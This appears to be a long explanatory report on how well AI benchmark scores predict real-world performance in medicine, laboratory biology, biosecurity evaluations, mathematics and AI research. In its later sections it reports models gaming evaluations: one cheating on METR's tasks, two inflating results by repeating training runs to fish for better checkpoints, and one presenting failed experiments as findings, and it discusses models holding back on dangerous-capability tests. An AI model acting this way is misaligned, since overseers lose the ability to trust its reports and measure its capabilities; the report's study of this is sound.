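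*BenchScope* (2026) shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. Across 4,576 open models, scores on the MATH competition problems and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, had a correlation of about +0.5. It was still +0.32 after allowing for model size. In a curated subset of 188 models, however, the correlation was −0.64, and among the 111 of those with 14 to 35 billion parameters it was −0.68. Range restriction alone can't explain the change of sign, because it can only move a correlation towards zero, not past it. The way the subset was chosen may have produced the negative correlation, or developers who tuned some of these models for mathematics may have made them worse at reasoning about stories. Choosing among those 111 models by MATH score would have tended to select one that did worse on MuSR.

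### Predicting a ranking and predicting a level

Multiple-choice scores can rank models fairly well and still be a bad guide to what the models can do, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If every model's score fell by 30 points, or by half, the test's correlation with any other test would stay the same. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from medical questions, average accuracy fell by 31 points but the top four models kept their order, though rankings on GPQA were less stable.

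A tester needs some results from a task to predict how high a model will score on it. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark in its index and uses the curve to convert a model's general score into an expected score on that benchmark. Fitting the curve requires other models' scores on the same benchmark.

Hangya and colleagues similarly predicted the written scores of models in training. They predicted each model's next written score from its multiple-choice score, using its three previous results on both versions to estimate the relationship. With multiple choice, the average error was at most 5.4 percentage points on any of the four skills. The error was about three points on the mathematics problems, but most of the scores there were very low, and the predictions ranked the models only moderately well (0.48). They recommend using multiple choice for frequent checks, since it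 takes less compute, and still running the written test from time to time.

Tests of professional work can have the same limitation. On the leaderboard that Zhu used, a model's GDPval result is an Elo rating, which reflects how often judges preferred its work to that of other models. The model with the highest rating could still produce work that an employer would have to redo. Someone would have to compare the work with the job's requirements to find out.

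## Do high medical exam scores carry over to work with patients?

Medicine is a good field for checking whether exam scores predict performance at work. Language models do very well on medical licensing exams, and researchers have also tested them with simulated patients, members of the public and people about to see a doctor.

### What a written case supplies

An exam question might ask what to do next for a 50-year-old woman with a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck, and a normal brain scan. A doctor who meets this woman first has to find out about these symptoms, recognize that they matter, and decide to order the scan.

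| Stage | In the clinic | In the exam item |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the history | She says that her head hurts, and the doctor has to ask how quickly the pain began | The stem describes the pain as sudden |
| Choosing tests | The doctor decides whether she needs a scan | The stem gives the result |
| Revising the diagnosis | The doctor suspects a bleed, sees a normal scan and has to reconsider | All the findings arrive together |
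| Communicating | She has to understand why she shouldn't go home yet | There is nobody to talk to |
| Acting under uncertainty | Several courses of action are defensible, including waiting | There are four options, and one is correct |

The exam question provides the history and test result, and turns an uncertain decision into a choice from a short list. It doesn't test the ability to revise a decision or communicate with a patient. Some questions are about which test to order, but they still list the options. In an article from Harvard Medical School, researcher Shreya Johri says exam cases also often contain medical terms or buzzwords that make the diagnosis easier.

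Some tests restore these stages. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, a model has to request each examination, blood test or scan for a simulated emergency patient with abdominal pain before it gives a diagnosis. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) covers a wider range of work, including writing clinical notes and communicating with patients.

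A model that does well on exams but badly with patients may lack medical knowledge that the exams did not test. Or it may have the knowledge but handle an open task badly, for instance by not asking about an important symptom. The user may also leave something out or not act on good advice. Training the model on more medicine would help with missing knowledge but might do little about the other two problems.

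### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten invented scenarios and answered as if the symptoms were their own. They chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

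Participants in three groups had to consult a model, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
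|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as participants with a model at choosing care, and better at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time.

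The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one. Even if every participant who named a relevant condition got it from the model, only about half of those who had seen one included it in their answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

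Participants could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap between models and participants, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

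Most of the 60-point gap in naming conditions therefore comes from the exchange with the user. But the models also seem to have been weak at judging how urgent a problem is. Even with the full scenario and only five options, they chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so many of the errors on that task would have occurred without a user.

### What exam items and simulated patients predicted

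Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted the trial's results. They had not preregistered this analysis. They gave the same three models 236 MedQA items that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios.

In all 30 pairings of three models with ten scenarios, the model's accuracy on the matching exam items was higher than participants' success at naming conditions when using that model. In 26 pairings, it was also higher than their success at choosing care. In several, the model scored above 80% on the exam items while participants scored below 20%. Exam accuracy was largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so a high score on the exam items for a condition did not mean that users with that condition would get good help.

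The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap. Only six items matched the tinnitus scenario, and a score of 80% on six items has a standard error of 16 percentage points. An item that mentions pneumonia may also ask how to treat it, and a correct answer to that is little evidence that a model can recognise it. Someone choosing between models wants to know whether people would do better with a higher-scoring one, and three models are too few to show this.

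Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real participants would perform. When Bean and colleagues replaced each participant with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants' rates. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real participants' success on the same scenario.

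Simulated patients may be too orderly and cooperative. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* gives them false beliefs. For each MedQA exam question, GPT-4o mini picks the wrong answer that would make the most plausible but misleading explanation, and the simulated patient starts the conversation believing it. Only a comparison with real people could show whether this makes the simulation more accurate.

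The trial's models are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The trial's participants were also paid £2.25 to work from a page of text and did not have real symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

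### Taking a history from a simulated patient

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, tested whether models can gather the facts that an exam case supplies. In their method, CRAFT-MD, one language model plays the patient from a written case and answers questions in everyday words. The model under test asks questions until it is ready to diagnose, and another model grades the diagnosis. The researchers used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. GPT-4 did best of the models they tested on these cases, with the following results.

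| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening statement only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summary contains only what the patient revealed, rewritten as a paragraph. GPT-4 scored four points higher with the summary than with the conversation when it had answer options, and one point higher without them, so having the facts scattered over many messages lowered its score only slightly. The gap between the summary and the full case is much larger, at 15 points with options and 21 without, and is mostly due to facts that never came up in the conversation.

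Dermatologists reviewed 45 of GPT-4's conversations about skin disease and judged the medical history complete in 71% of them. They could identify a single most likely diagnosis from only 53% of the conversations, so GPT-4 often stopped asking questions too early.

The last column of the table probably understates what GPT-4 knew because, as with other medical questions, some cases fit more than one diagnosis once the options were removed. But dermatologists scored 87% on the skin cases without options and 86% with them, which suggests that ambiguous cases don't fully explain GPT-4's scores in that column.

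*Guidelines For Rigorous Evaluation of Clinical LLMs For Conversational Reasoning* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, used 140 skin cases and added a format with 381 options, one for every disease in the set. After a conversation, GPT-4 scored 85.4% with four options, 57.2% with 381 and 39.9% with no options. Most of the drop came from facing hundreds of alternatives, and the rest from having to name the disease without a list. But the older GPT-3.5 did worse with 381 options (20.1%) than with none (44.4%), so a very long list can itself be difficult.

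Some of the missing facts may have been unavailable however well the model asked, because patients can't report scan results they haven't been shown. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, repeated the experiment with neurosurgery questions and added a simulated records system that gives examination findings and test results on request. On 218 questions without images or answer options, GPT-4o scored 78.4% with the written case, 30.3% when it could only talk to the patient, and 61.8% when it could also use the records system.

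Access to results recovered about two thirds of the drop, so a test with only a simulated patient can make a model look much worse at diagnosis than it is. Part of the drop was still due to how GPT-4o gathered information. Findings from examinations or tests appeared in 73% of the text-based cases, but GPT-4o requested them in about 30% of cases when it could talk only to the patient.

Ten neurosurgery residents (doctors in specialist training) took a short version of the same test. In conversations without answer options, they scored 70% and GPT-4o scored 28%. With options, the residents and GPT-4o scored about the same. The size of the residents' lead is uncertain because the comparison used only eight questions, and GPT-4o did far worse on the free-response questions among them than on the full set.

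The amount of information also affects which model does better. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested two newer models on patients with low back pain. Both generally did better with structured clinical information than with the patient's main complaint alone. DeepSeek's preliminary diagnoses were more accurate than ChatGPT's from the complaint alone, but ChatGPT showed stronger reasoning with the structured information. An exam that always supplies a full history would not show DeepSeek's advantage in diagnosing from the complaint alone.

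### Several decisions about one patient

Caring for a patient takes a series of decisions, and one mistake may cause harm. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of answering all k questions about a patient correctly is pᵏ. At 90% accuracy, this chance is 81% for two questions and 35% for ten.

Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, scored whole cases this way. They took 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four multiple-choice questions, and counted a case as passed only if the model got every question right. The last column of the table gives the expected pass rate if errors are independent, based on each model's accuracy on cases of the same length.

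| Model | Single questions correct | Whole cases correct | Whole cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Cha and colleagues call the difference between single-question and whole-case accuracy a consistency gap, and conclude that models have particular trouble with whole cases. Their figures don't support this. The observed and expected pass rates differ by at most 3.3 points, which is about one standard error for 189 cases. The gap also grew with the number of questions, but it would for any candidate who makes occasional mistakes. At 90% accuracy, the gap is 9 points for two questions and 24 for four.

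The design could not have revealed trouble with linked decisions anyway, as Cha and colleagues acknowledge. They put each question to the model in a separate chat, so no model had to act on its own earlier answer. In a clinic, an early error can make every later decision wrong, because the correct treatment for a mistaken diagnosis is still wrong for the patient. But a new test result can expose the error. If a model with 90% accuracy caught and corrected half of its mistakes, it would get through three decisions without an uncorrected error 86% of the time instead of 73%.

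Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* describes a study that did keep the context from one step to the next. To penalise uneven performance, the study plots a model's scores in five domains on five axes and measures the area of the resulting polygon. The penalty may be smaller than intended. Five scores of 80% cover 64% of the largest possible area, while four perfect scores and a zero, which have the same average, cover 60%.

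### Grading written advice

Many newer medical tests aren't multiple-choice. The model writes advice, and a grader compares it with a rubric, a list of qualities that a good answer should have. The best-known example, OpenAI's HealthBench, uses realistic health conversations and thousands of physician-written criteria that cover communication and awareness of context as well as accuracy.

Recent models do well on such tests. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026 and available to free users, performs about as well as the company's most advanced models on a set of health evaluations. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the model's answers scored higher than physicians' answers for accuracy, clarity and completeness.

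Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, found a similar lead for models in Kenya. They gave 507 cases written by nurses to five models, including OpenAI's o3, and compared the models' advice with that of Kenyan doctors. Physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing its source. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also led on safety. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, so specialists might have scored closer to the models.

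These results count against the idea that models only recognise answers in a list, since the models produced good advice without one, at least when the user had described the problem adequately. But the rubric measures only the reply, not what the reader does with it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whereas the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The groups are small, but the result fits with how Bean and colleagues' participants struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions.

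Some errors still come from the model's own medical judgement. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The models answered many questions accurately and safely, and GPT-5.5 did best. But all three underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk situations. The 2024 models had similar trouble choosing a level of care.

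### Models that lead the conversation

Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had to work out what to tell the model, whereas Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) leads the conversation itself. It runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, with no extra medical training. It is instructed to keep a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose the next question. Before it gives an assessment, it tells the patient what it has understood and asks for corrections.

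Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients of a Boston clinic in 2025. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched every chat to stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of patients at 98 and adds that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

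Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which lists were AMIE's rated them about as highly as the clinic doctors' lists. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's treatment plans and the doctors', but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

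This is good evidence that a current general model can take a usable history from real patients. The patients were easier than average, though, since each had one complaint, spoke English, could use a computer and needed neither emergency nor mental health care. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether patients were better off.

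*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that leads people through the steps of preparing for an appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults through its health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to the patient's situation, while medical safety was similarly high in every group. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

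Since safety and appropriateness were similar, the improvement probably came from organising the exchange rather than from extra medical knowledge. However, the study measured how people felt straight after the chat, and every group had a chatbot, so it does not show whether any group made better decisions than people without one.

### Clinicians who use a model

Medical training may help people describe a case and judge a model's reply. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of a rare inflammatory disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of those without. But medically trained people do not always use a model well. Bean and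 colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in ordinary care, which took place in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a model built into the medical records system. The model automatically checked their notes and gave advice. The officers treated 9,691 patients in the study between April and July 2025.

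Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. In one clinic, 329 patients had an officer with the model and only 24 had an officer without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The absolute benefit can only be modest because treatment failed for so few patients in either group.

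The model did improve the officers' written work. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the model. The odds of each were about 1.7 times as high. The model made no clear difference to whether officers used antibiotics correctly or how they managed high blood pressure.

Much of the model's advice had little chance to help because officers often did not follow it fully. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these consultations and partly in 57.3%. In 72% of cases, the experts found the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. As in the trial with the British public, useful information was often on the screen but did not lead to the right decision.

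The Kenyan trial was also too small to show much about the most serious outcomes, since only 33 patients died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events, which is on the scale of the Pennsylvania study of doctors' own exam scores.

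## Do high science scores carry over to laboratory work and research?

A biologist whose experiment has failed has to work out which of many steps went wrong, usually without a short list of possible causes. Two benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, try to measure this kind of practical knowledge using answer options written by experts. AI companies also use such tests to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

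### Laboratory problems with options

FutureHouse released the LAB-Bench benchmark in 2024. Its questions cover everyday tasks in biological research, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, looking something up in a database and planning work with DNA. For the troubleshooting questions, the writers put a mistake into a laboratory procedure, and the test-taker must choose what went wrong from the options.

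Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LABBench2* that the original benchmark compromised by using multiple-choice options because they are easy to grade, and by giving models the relevant figure instead of making them find it in a paper. Models have since come close to the maximum score or outscored people on several parts of it. On the new version, which has more than 1,900 tasks and mostly omits the options, models' accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower.

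The lack of answer options probably explains only part of that drop, because the new tasks are also harder in other ways. One set of questions about figures, all without options, comes in three versions, which give the model the figure, the whole paper, or neither. Accuracy was highest with the figure, lower with the paper, and lowest with neither. A model can therefore fail because it can't find the figure, even if it can interpret the figure well.

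The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The test-taker must pick out all the true statements in a list instead of choosing one option. In the version that Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each list has four to ten statements.

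Guessing rarely works in this format. Someone who tosses a coin for each of four statements gets all four right 6% of the time, and with ten statements the figure is 0.1%. Elimination also helps less, because ruling out three of four statements doesn't show that the fourth is true, so the test-taker has to verify each one. But the question writer has still supplied the possible causes, and thinking of them may be the hardest part in a real laboratory.

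Judging the statements together also magnifies differences between test-takers, as scoring whole medical cases does. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, a person who is right about 80% of statements gets full marks on 26% of questions, and a model that is right about 88% gets full marks on 46%. A lead of eight points per statement becomes a lead of 20 points in the score.

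METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues. This is a much fairer comparison than the usual one with GPQA, since the experts could look things up and stayed within their own fields. It is good evidence that o3 could answer such questions better than most virologists can in half an hour. It doesn't show how large o3's lead was per statement, or how the experts would have done with a day to think and a colleague to consult.

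### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models that do well on these benchmarks can help novices in a real laboratory. In a preregistered trial, they randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The researchers chose these models for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and on laboratory questions like those in LAB-Bench.

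Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
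| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected the forecasts from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents expected models to more than double the success rate. In the wet-lab study, five people succeeded without models and four with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.76).

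The trial had too few successes to estimate precisely the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for a ratio of about 2.15, which lies inside the interval, so the result doesn't rule out the effect they were looking for. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

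The result is more informative in percentage points, where an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. This excludes the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. Models did not enable a large share of these novices to finish the work in eight weeks, but they may or may not have doubled a small chance of finishing.

The secondary results mostly favoured the models:

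- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with models also got there about six days sooner.
- Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures for that task were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).
- People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- An analysis that pooled the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the low completion rates, estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

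Most of this evidence is only suggestive. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether models help, and a two-sided test would double the 0.025 to 0.05. Some participants also stopped coming, so the remaining groups are not quite the ones that were randomly assigned. Still, the consistent direction of the results across so many steps makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

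### A novice's success and a model's knowledge

The trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help, which depended on more than what the model knew. The model had to give correct advice, but the novice also had to ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and carry out the steps by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that both benchmarks consist of questions that experts wrote in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask next. Two in five of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because people can learn things from watching someone's hands that they can't learn from text.

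Poor laboratory results can't be blamed entirely on the users, because the models also made mistakes, just as they gave some of the bad advice in the British medical trial. When participants had to join pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Laurent and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models without novice users. Newer models were still unreliable at tasks that depend on copying and editing long sequences exactly, though access to software tools helped considerably.

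Models helped much more with tasks done on a computer, which don't require manual skill. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including both benchmarks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

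The two trials differ in more than the need for manual skill. Many of the questions in the computer trial came from benchmarks on which the models already did well, so a novice could do well by copying the model's answer. The written and multiple-choice tasks also had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without models. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that benchmark scores predict how much a model helps with tasks that resemble the benchmark.

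No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still drew on the 153-person trial for its evidence about laboratory work. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a reflection by someone who worked on the trial, recommends running such trials every six months and starting to design trials for experts.

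### Ruling a danger in or out

AI companies set levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and use test scores to help decide whether a model has reached them. A set of questions is quick and cheap to run, so it can be a first filter before a slow and expensive trial. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials, in which the models notably helped novices, contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

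A low score can be more informative in this process than a high one. If dangerous help requires certain knowledge, a model that lacks the knowledge can't give that help. But a model that has the knowledge doesn't necessarily make harm possible, because doing harm would also take materials, manual skill, time and a person who intends it. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

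A low score can be stronger evidence against danger than a high score is for it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of models that could give dangerous help would score above some threshold, and so would 70% of models that couldn't. A score above the threshold would then multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by about 1.4 (0.95/0.70), while a score below it would cut those odds to a sixth (0.05/0.30).

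That reassurance depends on the model having answered as well as it could. If a quarter of the dangerous models scored low because they refused to answer or deliberately held back, a low score would multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, and the company would learn almost nothing from it. On one set of virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal as zero, which makes sense for measuring what the public can get out of the model but not for measuring what it knows.

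A company that wants to rule out a danger therefore needs to show several things:

- The knowledge in the test is necessary for the harm, and the model couldn't work around its absence with search or software.
- The model made a full effort, without refusals, in a set-up at least as good as a determined user could build.
- The questions cover the relevant ground. Beam's developer, for instance, ran only the text questions, which leaves out more than half of the virology test.
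- Later changes to the model or its tools won't supply what it lacked on the day of the test.

To show that a model is dangerous, a company needs evidence that the score reflects knowledge rather than cues in the answer options, and that people can use this knowledge to get results they couldn't otherwise achieve. The laboratory trial tested the second point and found at most a modest benefit for novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users will improve, and trained people may benefit more.

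The virology test also no longer works as a first filter for the leading models, because they now outscore most experts and only a low score could clear a model. Companies therefore have to run harder tests or trials, or adopt safeguards without waiting for proof. GovAI's reflection favours developing the safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. The model had cheated on METR's tasks, so METR did not consider its own figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on the trend continuing and the other scores being sound.

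### New mathematics

Researchers can also give models problems whose answers nobody knows, so there are no options and no answer key. The most impressive results have come in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

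Neither lucky guessing nor clues in the options can explain these results. They are far stronger evidence of expertise than 96% on GPQA, because professional mathematicians had tried the same problems for decades. Models have progressed just as rapidly on tests without answer options. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier as recently as early 2026.

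The evidence is about mathematics, though, and about the problems that models managed to solve. It does not reveal how many others they tried.

### Inventing a training method

Results in AI research are much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way of training a language model. Their methods were judged against a recent one by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

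Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement over a strong starting point, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% without the deduction for making training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods that it had access to.

Both models then inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a higher score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). People would therefore have to check everything such a model reports, which would take up much of the time the model was meant to save.

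The models had trouble with more than coming up with ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the human paper in training, but they did not fully match it either. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. The test used only one invention, so the models might have done better on others.

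### Research questions without a target

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models an even less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper that answered it and was good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

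Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault in its computing environment, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The reviewers also found its first ideas similar to their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The model's poor judgement hurt its research. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. In one project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It left more than half of its budget unused in both projects. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

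The reviewers knew that a model had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are a very small sample. But the faults they describe are basic, and blind review has its own problems. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a paper by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues note that the system had entered three papers and one passed. If each had a 70% chance, at least one would pass 97% of the time, so a single acceptance shows little.

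### Whether easy checking explains the difference

One explanation for the gap is that models do well where results are easy to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which discusses the same two case studies, contrasts open-ended research with the tasks on which agents have made progress, where success is easy to verify.

| Task | Candidate answers | Precise goal | Cheap and exact check | Result in 2026 |
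|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 96% correct |
| Open problem in mathematics | No | Yes | Yes, for a formal proof | Several famous problems solved |
| Inventing a training method | No | Yes | No, runs are slow and scores vary | At best 15% of the human gain |
| Open-ended research question | No | No | No | Both papers rejected |

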